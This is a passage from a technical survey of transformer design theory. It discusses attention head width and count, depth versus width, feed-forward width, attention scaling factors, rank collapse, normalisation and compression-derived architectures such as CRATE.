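Width seems to matter more for matching (queries and keys) than for copying (values). In the smaller models, eight heads with 512-wide queries and keys and 128-wide values scored 37.8, while eight heads with the two widths swapped scored 31.3. Part of the gain may come from position encoding, which takes up 64 dimensions of each head's queries and keys whatever their width. This leaves 448 dimensions for matching content alone when queries and keys are 512 wide, but only 64 when they are 128 wide.

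Tokui and colleagues also counted retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage when the model copies from it. In the smaller models, they found about 7 out of 96 heads at width 128 and about 6 out of 24 at width 512. The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, so they held a much larger share of the attention parameters when heads were wide. Wide heads kept their advantage even when the attention matrices were frozen during long-context training. With the matrices frozen, the score changed by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points from the pre-trained model at the three widths, and unfreezing them added about 2 points at each. The advantage therefore can't be explained by better adaptation of the attention matrices. Tokui and colleagues suggest that wide heads make it easier for the rest of the model to adapt.

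### Storing relations between tokens

Adler's argument for narrow heads concerns relations that a layer has memorised, such as "Paris" to "France". There are $m$ items and $m'$ directed relations between them, which together form a graph. Given any selection of the items as context, the layer has to determine, for each item, which of its related items are present. Adler measures cost by the total key width, $D_K = h\,d_k$, and proves that a layer able to store any such graph needs at least

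$$D_K \ge c\,\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

for some constant $c$. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, this is a counting argument. Choosing $m'$ relations out of about $m^2$ possible pairs takes on the order of $m' \log(m^2/m')$ bits, and the query and key matrices have $2\,d_{\text{model}} D_K$ parameters in which to store them.

This lower bound is the same for one head as for a hundred. The case for splitting comes from interference between overlapping token vectors. In Adler's construction, a head identifies an item by taking dot products with the vectors of all $B$ items it is responsible for. The false readings add up to noise of about $\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$, while the correct score is about $d_k$. The head therefore needs a width of at least

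$$d_k \sim \frac{B^2}{d_{\text{model}}^2}\,\log m .$$

Because $B$ is squared, halving the number of items per head cuts the necessary width to a quarter, so two such heads together need half the width of the original head. The benefit stops at about $d_{\text{model}}$ items per head, where a width of order $\log m$ is enough.

For example, suppose there are 50,000 tokens with one relation each and the embedding dimension is 512. With natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, 98 heads of width 11 give a total width of about 1,060, while a single head needs about 103,000. The standard split would provide 512. No query here has more than one target, so the single head's larger requirement doesn't come from averaging over several tokens.

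In a much larger model the same task is trivial. With GPT-3's embedding dimension of 12,288, four heads need a total of about 44 and one head needs about 180. Filling a layer of that size would take about 35 million relations, or 700 per token, by the same rough formula. Nobody knows how many relations a real layer stores. Adler also notes that the single-head figure applies only to this kind of construction, and that a different single-head design might do better.

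In experiments with up to 4,096 items, Adler trained query and key matrices on fixed random token vectors. The smallest sufficient total width closely followed $m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$. The best number of heads was roughly proportional to $m/d_{\text{model}}$, and on the main grid of tests, each head was between 5 and 24 dimensions wide at the smallest sufficient total width. Most of these tests combined heads by taking the highest score for each pair. Using a softmax in each head required more total width, but several heads still did better than one when the vectors were crowded. The same was true when the layer had to retrieve a message from the related item.

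The most realistic test used a full transformer layer, with a small feed-forward part and frozen GPT-2 vectors for 6,144 common tokens. The prompt contained 16 pairs of tokens, each pair summed into a single vector, followed by a query token. The model had to recall which token was related to the query, find the pair containing it and output the other member, so all the information it needed from the pairs was in one position. At every total key width from 64 to 512, at least one way of dividing the width among several heads beat a single head, and at 512 the best divisions were nearly perfect. With a single head and a width of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the rest stalled at about 81%.

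Only some runs collapsed, which suggests a training problem as well as a lack of capacity. Eight heads of width 8 were too narrow to do well, so splitting can go too far. Freezing the token vectors gives clean evidence about interference, but it prevents the model from learning vectors that overlap less where it matters, as a real model can.

Hsu and Xu note that this theory covers only attention scores, and they prove a related advantage for the values. The task is to use linear classifiers to read both the smallest and the largest number in a list from the output of one layer. For a list of just over 20,000 whole numbers, each up to 100 million, a single head needs value vectors of at least 10,000 bits each, or 625 dimensions at 16 bits per entry. Two heads can do it with 148 dimensions each and fewer bits.

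### Do more heads make training easier?

Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey (2025), in *Leaner Transformers*, defend larger numbers of heads on grounds of trainability. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which is how much more it stretches some directions than others. A high condition number tends to slow down gradient-based training. They join the outputs of all the heads for $N$ tokens into one $N \times h\,d_k$ matrix and assume that its entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. If $h\,d_k$ is larger than $N$, its condition number is about

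$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{h\,d_k} + \sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{h\,d_k} - \sqrt{N}},$$

which approaches 1 as heads are added.

The formula depends on $h$ and $d_k$ only through their product, so it doesn't favor narrow heads when $h\,d_k$ is fixed. Saratchandran and colleagues acknowledge that wider heads would have the same effect, and say they chose more heads because heads can run in parallel. The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Heads in one layer average the same tokens, so their outputs aren't independent, and the number of tokens in a long context is far larger than $h\,d_k$.

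Their experiments add heads of constant width and remove layers. An image classifier with 7 layers of 16 heads, and feed-forward layers half as wide as the original's, reached 80.4% accuracy with 40 million parameters. The original, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 87 million parameters, reached 80.1%. A BERT variant with 10 layers of 24 heads matched one with 16 layers of 12 heads on a set of language tasks, with 29% fewer parameters. The image model's measured condition numbers did fall as heads were added. These results suggest that small models may have too many layers and too few attention heads in each, but they don't compare narrow heads with wide ones.

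### What pruning can show

Removing heads from a trained model often does little harm, which suggests that many narrow heads may not be necessary. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a translation model with 16 heads per layer and a BERT model with 12. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and removing half of those improved the translations. Most layers could run on their single best head. One exception was the last layer connecting the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points.

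Removing heads from the whole model at once was more damaging. Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply when they pruned more. When two heads do the same job, removing either one can have little effect as long as the other remains.

Being able to prune heads after training also doesn't show that they were unnecessary during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment at different stages of training a smaller translation model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, which suggests that all the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and the model kept 85 to 90% of its score. So some heads became unimportant as the model learned. Perhaps a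 model needs spare heads early on so that some of them find useful patterns. Testing this would require training a model with the pruned shape from scratch and comparing it with the pruned model.

Adler interprets removable heads as a sign that a layer has more capacity than its task uses. This is plausible, especially for a BERT model tested on one narrow task after learning to predict general text. Tokui and colleagues' more recent work on retrieval heads gives a reason not to judge importance by one kind of test. Most heads in their models aren't retrieval heads, but they may still be useful for other things. In any case, pruning reduces the attention budget, so it can't show whether the same budget would have worked better as fewer, wider heads.

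### Why both cases can be right

The arguments for wide heads and for narrow heads rest on different assumptions about how close the competing answers are. In 512 dimensions, a random query's dot products with two random perpendicular points typically differ by only about 0.06. A narrow head that projects the points onto 64 random directions adds an error of about 0.18 to this difference, so its choice is close to a guess. But if the query is a rough copy of one point, with a dot product of 0.8, the head's highest estimate for 1,000 unrelated points is only about 0.4, so it usually finds the right one. The nearest-point theorem averages the error over queries that mostly produce near-ties, whereas Adler's theorem concerns a fixed list of relations, for which the head can learn keys that score the right answer well above the others.

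Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, combine both considerations in one formula. Their layer has to copy and add up earlier tokens, each with 8 dimensions of content. Heads narrower than 8 lose some of the content, while having too few heads makes it harder to pick out the right positions. When the layer sums the last four tokens and has a total width of 256, their error bound is lowest with 32 heads of width 8, each just wide enough to carry one token's content. This split also gave the lowest error in their experiment.

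*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) argues for narrow heads. It treats each head as a noisy estimate and favours averaging many of them, provided their errors are not too correlated. The best width grows extremely slowly with training data, which the paper considers consistent with the common head width of 64. The table compares this theory with the others for a model with $d = 8{,}192$, a vocabulary of 50,000, a context of 4,096 tokens and a trillion training tokens, again using natural logarithms and setting unknown constants to 1.

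| Argument | Suggested head width | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any attention pattern (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | sequence length | 4,096 |
| Nearest point (Amsel and colleagues) | $d$ | 8,192 |
| Sparse patterns (cited by Amsel and colleagues) | log of sequence length | 8 |
| Stored relations, without softmax (Adler) | log of vocabulary | 11 |
| Stored relations, with softmax (Adler) | squared log of vocabulary | 117 |
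| Averaging noisy estimates (*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*) | at most the square root of the log of training size | 5 |

Only one value falls between 64 and 128, and that is probably a coincidence. The formula behind it has an unknown constant and a squared logarithm. The logarithm is squared only because Adler's construction keeps the sizes of the weights fixed while the softmax divides scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and a trained head can make up for that division with larger weights.

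Measured performance doesn't single out a width either. Translation quality, BERT's scores and pre-training loss all stay nearly flat when the width changes by a factor of four with equal compute. Within that range, designers can choose the width for convenience, and hardware gives some reasons to avoid the extremes. Each attention score takes one exponential and about $2d_k$ multiplications, counting the weighted sum of values. At a fixed $h\,d_k$, going from width 64 to width 8 leaves the number of multiplications unchanged but requires eight times as many exponentials, which chips compute much more slowly than multiplications. Very wide heads use more of a chip's small fast memory per token. Together with software that ties the width to the head count, these factors explain the usual widths better than any of the theorems, though they don't explain why the usual width is 64 or 128 instead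 of the 256 that GLM-5 uses.

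## Depth, feed-forward width and scale factors

Adding a second layer removes many of the limits that theorists have proved for the heads of a single layer. This suggests that extra heads or width can't easily replace depth. There is a proof of this for one simple lookup task, and it is short enough to follow in full.

### Why a lookup takes two layers

In the induction task, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the current token is the final "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer is "b". Trained language models contain heads that do this, called induction heads.

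Two layers with one head each are enough. In the first layer, every position copies the token just before it. In the second, the final "a" attends to the latest position whose copied token is "a" and retrieves the token at that position. The embedding dimension doesn't have to grow with the sequence, and for $n$ tokens the numbers need only about $\log n$ bits of precision.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer must be far larger. Its size, measured as heads × embedding dimension × bits per number, must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The proof starts with a game in which Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit in that place. Alice can send him one message, but she doesn't know his number. Her message must be at least $k$ bits long, because otherwise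 two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them wherever they differ.

If a one-layer transformer could solve the induction task, Alice and Bob could use it to play this game. They write down the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\; e_2\, f_2\; \dots\; e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Alice fills in each $f_i$ with her bits. Bob puts a "?" in the $e$ slot with his number and a 0 in all the others. The correct output at the final "?" is the token after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants. One head's output at that position is

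$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

where $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of Alice's tokens, $A$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by the token's value vector, and $B$ and $Z_B$ are the sums for all the other tokens. The last token is always "?", so its query is always the same and Alice can work out $A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's number. For each head she sends $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$, suitably rounded, and Bob finishes the calculation. Her message has a length of order $h \times m \times p$ bits for $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits per number. It has to be at least $k$ bits long, and $k$ is about half the sequence length.

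The proof allows any computation after the attention step, so a bigger feed-forward layer doesn't help here, although it did for XOR. A single layer can do the task only if it carries nearly the whole sequence to the last position. With 16-bit numbers, the eight heads of the 2017 base model could carry something like 30,000 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer of that size until the sequence has tens of thousands of tokens. Training is a separate obstacle. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on this task and two-layer models were not.

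### Chains of lookups

A harder version of the task repeats the lookup. In "baebcabebdea", the first lookup leads to the "b" in seventh place. The previous "b" is followed by "c", so the second lookup gives "c". *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ lookups, with one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension, so the number of layers need not grow in proportion to $k$.

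The transformer does the lookups for every position at once. After two layers, each position stores the location its own lookup leads to. In the third layer, each position attends to that location and copies the result stored there, which takes it two steps along the chain. The fourth layer takes it four steps, and each further layer doubles the distance.

They also show that a model much narrower than $k$ needs at least order $\log k$ layers if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture is that many machines with small memories, exchanging messages in rounds, need about $\log N$ rounds to tell a ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$. Such machines can simulate a transformer in a fixed number of rounds per layer, so a very shallow transformer for this task would disprove the conjecture.

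Trained models followed the formula closely. On sequences of 100 tokens, four-layer models handled chains of up to 4 lookups, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns resembled the steps of the theoretical solution. Recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time, need either $k$ layers or a very large memory.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extends the analysis to tasks with choices and dead ends. The prompt lists the one-way connections between $N$ points, and the model has to find a path by writing down one move at a time, going back whenever it gets stuck. If the points are densely connected, a version of the Alice and Bob argument shows that a single layer needs a size of order $N^2$ just to find where the connection from a given point leads. Two layers can do the whole search with a size of order $N \log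 N$. With $k \ge 3$ layers, the model can also look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer model can learn the search by gradient-based training on suitable examples. Their comparison measures how much information one layer has to deliver to a position, so it doesn't show that the two-layer model has fewer parameters or runs faster.

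These results give a good reason to have more than one layer, but they are a poor guide for models with dozens. A chain of a million lookups would need only 21 layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Models can also write out intermediate steps, which runs all their layers again for every new token. Even a one-layer model can follow a chain of $k$ lookups if it writes about $k$ extra tokens.

Depth constrains a model more on tasks whose steps can't be combined in this way. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as a parallel computer with a fixed number of stages, and notes that writing intermediate tokens makes it strictly more powerful. Nobody knows how many steps a model must do in sequence to predict one token of ordinary text.

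### Deep or wide?

Each layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, so doubling a model's width adds as many parameters as quadrupling its depth. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that trading width for depth hardly affects the loss. A model with 6 layers and an embedding dimension of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a dimension of 1,600. The number of heads and the feed-forward width had similarly small effects.

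A 3% difference in loss still matters, though. By their own formula, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so a 3% improvement takes nearly 50% more parameters. Models with similar loss can also differ in other ways. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites work by Tay and colleagues in which depth had an unusually large effect on performance after fine-tuning.

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argue that Kaplan and colleagues had averaged over two different regimes. Their theory measures how strongly a model's output links one half of the input, $A$, to the other half, $B$. The separation rank is the smallest $R$ for which the output is a sum of $R$ products,

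$$y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(A)\, g'_r(B).$$

If $R = 1$, the effect of one half doesn't depend on what the other half contains. A higher rank allows more complicated dependence.

To make this calculable, they remove the softmax, the ReLU and the normalisation. Each layer then multiplies three copies of its input, one each from the query, the key and the value, so after $L$ layers the output is a polynomial of degree about $3^L$. While $3^L$ is smaller than the embedding dimension $d$, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as $3^L$, and a shallower model would have to be enormously wide to match it. Beyond that point, the vectors have too few dimensions to use all the products, so the logarithm grows only as $L \times d$ and depth has no clear advantage over width.

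Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers. As predicted, a deeper model beat a shallower one of the same size only if it was wide enough. Below that width it did worse, which the theory had not predicted. They fitted the width at which a given depth stops being the best choice:

$$\ln d = 5.04 + 0.0555\,L.$$

From this fit they concluded that most of the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest slightly too deep, with 96 layers where 80 would have been best. The theory also predicts an exponential relation, but its coefficient of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ is 20 times larger than the fitted one. Taken literally, the theoretical coefficient would end the special advantage of depth after 9 layers in a model as wide as GPT-3. The fit also covers only widths from about 200 to 1,100, a narrow range for estimating an exponential.

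Later studies give very different rules. In the formula that Liu and Gore fitted, width and depth contribute $c_d/d$ and $c_\ell/\ell$ to the loss. Minimising the sum for a fixed number of parameters gives

$$\frac{d}{\ell} = \frac{c_d}{2c_\ell},$$

so the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every size. Doubling or halving this ratio raises the size-dependent part of the loss by only 5 to 6%, which helps to explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw so little effect. The Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer models all have shapes close to the predicted optimum.

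In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) conclude that width should grow much faster than depth. At about 7 billion parameters, their 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 higher than their 32-layer model's. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* reports the opposite trend in 152 small models. The table shows how the best depth changes under each rule when the width doubles.

| Source | Best depth when width doubles | Model sizes (parameters) |
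|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 12 more layers | 1 million to 600 million |
| Fahim and Karim | × 1.3 | 17 million to 7 billion |
| Liu and Gore | × 2 | fitted to existing models |
| *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | × 3.2 | 0.3 million to 50 million |

Some of this disagreement may come from the sizes tested. Twelve more layers would more than double the depth of a 10-layer model but add only about a quarter to a 50-layer one, so a single curve could look steep in small models and flat in large ones. The studies still disagree about how wide a model of a given depth should be. At 40 layers, the fit by Levine and colleagues gives a width of about 1,400, while the best 50-million-parameter model in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* has 40 layers and a width of roughly 320. That sweep used attention heads only four dimensions wide and no depth-specific tuning, so its rule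 may not apply to normal models.

Many developers scale width and depth together. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory can't show that this makes the best use of compute. There is also no strong reason to give every layer the same width. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), the vectors narrow to 30% of their full width three quarters of the way through the model and then widen again. This shape beat constant width at every size tested. Based on the fitted scaling curves, it would match a constant-width 2-billion-parameter model with 78% of that model's training compute.

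### The fourfold feed-forward layer

"Attention Is All You Need" gives no reason for making the feed-forward layer four times as wide as the embedding width $d$. The ratio has remained common, but many newer models use gated feed-forward layers. These have three matrices instead of two, so a ratio of 8/3 gives them the same $8d^2$ parameters.

The nearest thing to a derivation comes from Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*. It concerns how small changes in a layer's input affect its output before training, when the weights are random. For any given input, ReLU switches off about half of the $m$ hidden neurons. The other $m/2$ have to respond to changes in all $d$ input directions, which is possible only if $m \ge 2d$. At exactly twofold width, some directions barely get through. The condition number of the active part of the first matrix is

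$$\kappa = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2d/m}}{1 - \sqrt{2d/m}},$$

which is about 10 at threefold width, 5.8 at fourfold and 3 at eightfold. Everett presents fourfold width as much better conditioned than the minimum. That's true, but the formula improves smoothly and nothing special happens at four. For GELU and SiLU, two smoother alternatives to ReLU, the minimum is about 2.2 and 2.6.

It is also unclear why the layer should pass on every direction, since the residual stream already carries the input past it unchanged. Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse design in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*. They replaced each feed-forward layer with a stack of smaller ones that each squeeze the vector to fewer than $d$ numbers and then expand it again. No single small layer can pass on every direction, though several in a row might. With wider vectors and fewer layers,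 these models matched standard ones from 113 million to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones needed 8.7% less training compute for the same average accuracy.

Earlier tests in language models, including one by Kaplan and colleagues, had found that narrowing the hidden layer worked worse than widening it. Liao and colleagues' result shows that a language model can perform well without a wide hidden layer, but it doesn't show that narrowing is better, because they changed several things at once.

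Direct tests give only mild support to using fourfold width in every layer, so it is mostly a convention, though a reasonable one. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025) compares fourfold with twofold width in 24-layer models. Fourfold width did better on both datasets, but when the twofold model had a larger embedding dimension to make up for the lost parameters, the difference on one dataset was not statistically significant. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) keeps the total feed-forward width fixed and divides it unevenly among layers, based on how much each layer rearranges the token vectors. Several of these divisions did better than a uniform width in models of 128 to 440 million parameters.

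### Dividing by √d_k

The division of attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ does have a derivation. Suppose the $d_k$ numbers in a query and in a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product $q_i k_i$ then has mean 0 and variance 1, and the variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q \cdot k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_k} \operatorname{Var}(q_i k_i) = d_k .$$

A typical score therefore has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{d_k}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ reduces it to about 1 at any head width.

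Large scores can shrink the gradients that pass through the softmax. With two tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the attention weight $\alpha$ by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times that amount. At width 64, two unscaled scores typically differ by about 11. One token then gets almost all the attention, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is about 0.00001, and training can hardly adjust the scores. After division by 8, the difference is about 1.4 and $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.16. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why unscaled dot products worked badly in wide heads, but this calculation supports their suspicion.

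The argument for dividing attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ applies to a model with random weights. During training, a head learns to give matching tokens similar queries and keys, so the products of their components no longer average zero. If the average is $c$, the score of a matching pair is about $c\,d_k$, as in Adler's construction with random keys, where $c$ is 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ reduces this score to $c\sqrt{d_k}$, which still grows as heads get wider, while dividing by $d_k$ reduces it to $c$.

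This is why maximal update parametrisation, or μP, divides attention scores by $d_k$. μP is a set of rules for scaling initial weights, learning rates and attention scores so that each training step changes a model's internal signals by about the same amount at every width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented it for large models in *Tensor Programs V*.

The rule for learning rates follows from the same kind of sum. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A neuron with $n$ inputs has $n$ weights, and their changes all push its output in the direction that reduces the error. The effects add up instead of cancelling, so the total change in the output grows in proportion to $n$. To keep that total the same at every width, the learning rate for these weights has to fall as $1/n$. A model of width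 8,192 needs a rate 64 times smaller than a model of width 128.

With such rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the model widens, so developers can find it with a small model. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model. They also transferred settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large, which has 350 million, and again beat the published results.

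The choice between dividing attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and by $d_k$ matters only if head width changes. Most developers widen models by adding heads of the same width, and then the two rules differ by a constant factor that the learned weights can absorb.

### Attention alone makes all tokens alike

Each head outputs an average of value vectors, and averaging over and over makes things more alike. Take two tokens that are single numbers, $a$ and $-a$, and let each attend to both. If queries, keys and values all equal the tokens themselves, each token gives itself a score of $a^2$ and the other a score of $-a^2$, and the softmax gives

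$$a_{\text{new}} = a \tanh(a^2).$$

If $a$ starts at 1, five such layers reduce it successively to 0.76, 0.40, 0.063, 0.00024 and $10^{-11}$. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens have similar scores, which makes the next average more even. For small $a$, each layer roughly cubes it.

Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that this happens in general to attention-only models, as Everett recounts. All the token vectors approach a single vector, and the distance between them shrinks doubly exponentially with depth. Theorists call this rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank 1. Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by magnifying small differences, but they treat each position separately, so they can't restore a difference that has disappeared.

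The residual stream adds each layer's input to its output, and these skip connections can prevent the collapse. In the example, the update becomes $a + a\tanh(a^2)$, so $a$ never shrinks. Skip connections don't prevent collapse for all weights, and Everett cites work showing that the outcome depends on the value and output matrices.

Collapse also stops training. If all the tokens are identical, their average is the same whatever the attention weights are, so the queries and keys have no effect on the output and, as Noci and colleagues proved, their gradients vanish. This argument for skip connections is one of the stronger justifications for any part of the architecture, but it doesn't show that they are the only remedy, since He and colleagues trained deep transformers without them by modifying attention.

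### Where to normalise, and how to scale with depth

Post-Norm, used in the 2017 model, rescales the whole residual stream. The newer Pre-Norm rescales only the copy that each component receives. Everett explains the difference by how much each layer adds relative to what is already in the stream. With Pre-Norm at random initialisation, each layer adds a vector of about the same length, nearly perpendicular to the stream. The stream's length therefore grows as $\sqrt{\ell}$ after $\ell$ layers, and the next layer's relative contribution falls as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Post-Norm resets the length every time, so every layer changes the stream by the same proportion.

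Repeated changes of that size leave the gradient with only a few directions after many layers, because every pass through a layer's weights and activation weakens some of them. This rank loss is different from the one that makes tokens alike. Everett measured it in feed-forward networks without attention, then trained the networks to classify small images. Post-Norm networks failed when they were deep and had large initial weights, the same settings in which the gradient had collapsed to 1 or 2% of its possible directions. Pre-Norm networks trained at every setting tested.

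The drawback of Pre-Norm is that deep layers contribute less. In trained language models, removing any one of them often has little effect.

Several theorists recommend multiplying each layer's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a model with $L$ layers. Random contributions from $L$ layers add up to about $\sqrt{L}$ times one contribution, so this factor keeps the total about the same size at any depth. Yang et al. (2024) and Bordelon et al. (2024) reached this rule by extending μP to depth, so that learning rates transfer between models with different numbers of layers. CompleteP (Dey et al., 2025) uses $1/L$ instead, so that every layer keeps learning new features. The choice of factor affects comparisons of deep and wide models, because a deep model with the wrong scaling may perform worse only because it trained badly. Many leading models use no such factor, however, and Everett suggests that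 the benefit of stronger contributions from each layer may outweigh the resulting loss of rank.

Theory can tell us more about scale factors than about sizes because a scale factor uses no parameters. Dividing by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ takes nothing away from the rest of the model, so theorists only have to find the rule that keeps signals and updates stable as the model grows. This trainability argument gives the power of $d_k$ or $L$ but not the constant in front, which developers still have to tune. Depth and feed-forward width both use parameters, so increasing one leaves fewer for the other. The proof that induction takes two layers concerns expressivity and sets a minimum depth, and the twofold feed-forward width is at most a minimum for random weights. Above those minimums, developers choose both sizes by experiment, but the loss changes so slowly with shape that experiments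 haven't identified the best choice.

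## Deriving the whole architecture from one principle

Skip connections and the division of attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ are justified by unrelated arguments. Some theorists have tried to replace such separate arguments with a single goal, and to show that a transformer layer is a way of achieving it. This could also explain the choice of head count and width, if some values served the goal better than others. But a principle that fits eight heads, one head and no heads equally well only redescribes the architecture without explaining why it was designed that way.

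### A layer as one step of compression

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from the premise that good token vectors lie close to a small number of low-dimensional subspaces. Let $Z$ be the table of stream vectors, with $N$ rows for the tokens and $d$ columns. Let $U_k$ be a $d \times p$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$-th of $K$ subspaces. The network should make this quantity, the sparse rate reduction, as large as possible:

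$$R(Z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(ZU_k) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0, \qquad R(Y) = \tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + \frac{m}{N\epsilon^2}\,Y^\top Y\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of columns of $Y$, and $\lVert Z \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero numbers in $Z$. $R$ estimates how much information it takes to record the vectors to precision $\epsilon$. The first term rewards vectors that spread out, the second rewards vectors that are cheap to describe within the subspaces, and the third penalises nonzero numbers. For two tokens in two dimensions, with the axes as subspaces and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the values are:

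| Token vectors | $R(Z)$ | $\sum R(ZU_k)$ | Difference | Nonzero numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4.615 | 3.932 | 0.683 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 4.615 | 3.932 | 0.683 | 4 |
| (1, 0) twice | 2.652 | 2.308 | 0.344 | 2 |

The best arrangement puts one token on each axis.

Each layer of their network, CRATE, improves the objective in two half-steps. The first lowers the sum over subspaces by gradient descent. The exact gradient contains the inverse of $I + \beta A_k$, where $A_k = ZU_kU_k^\top Z^\top$ holds the dot products between all pairs of tokens within subspace $k$, and $\beta = p/(N\epsilon^2)$. Inverses are expensive, so Yu, Buchanan and colleagues approximate this one by $I - \beta A_k$. A descent step then adds to each token a sum of tokens weighted by their dot products, which is attention without a softmax. They argue that a token should draw only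 on tokens from its own subspace, and they apply a softmax to the dot products to pick those out. The result is one head per subspace, with

$$W_k^{QK} = W_k^{OV} = U_kU_k^\top .$$

Multiple heads and the residual addition follow from the objective, because the sum over subspaces becomes a sum over heads and a gradient step adds something to the current value. (The derived step also shrinks the old vector slightly, but CRATE omits this shrinkage.) The softmax over tokens doesn't follow. The first version of the paper (2023) derives a softmax for cleaning up a single noisy token, but it runs over subspaces, so it chooses among heads rather than tokens. The approximation of the inverse is also rough, since it works only when $\beta A_k$ is small. In the first row of the table this value is 50, so the inverse should be 1/51, but the approximation gives −49.

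The second half-step writes each token as a sparse combination of $d$ learned directions, the columns of a matrix $D$:

$$Z \leftarrow \text{ReLU}\left(Z + \eta\,(Z - ZD^\top)D - \eta\lambda\right).$$

The ReLU comes from requiring nonnegative coefficients and penalising large ones. But the derivation doesn't produce the usual feed-forward layer, which has two matrices of size $d \times 4d$. CRATE's layer has one $d \times d$ matrix, and so an eighth of the parameters. The term $R(Z)$, which was supposed to keep tokens apart, drops out of the calculation because Yu, Buchanan and colleagues assume that $D$ is close to a rotation and leaves $R$ unchanged.

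### CRATE and its successors in practice

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues trained CRATE to classify images and then measured the compression and sparsity terms after each layer. Both terms improved in most layers, although the training loss included neither. The terms hardly improved in untrained networks, so the layers do roughly what their designers intended only after training.

CRATE was less accurate than ordinary transformers, and two later designs changed it in different ways. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRATE-α, which rebuilt the second half-step with $4d$ directions instead of $d$, a separate output matrix, and a skip connection. These changes raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points respectively. All three make the layer more like an ordinary feed-forward layer, which also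 has a fourfold width.

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subspaces and drops the feed-forward layer. The table compares these models with ordinary transformers, giving parameters in millions.

| Model | Test | Result | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE (23) | ImageNet accuracy | 70.8% | 72.4% (22) |
| CRATE (78) | ImageNet accuracy | 71.3% | 71.5% (6) |
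| CRATE-α, base size | ImageNet accuracy, more training data | 81.2% | 84.0% |
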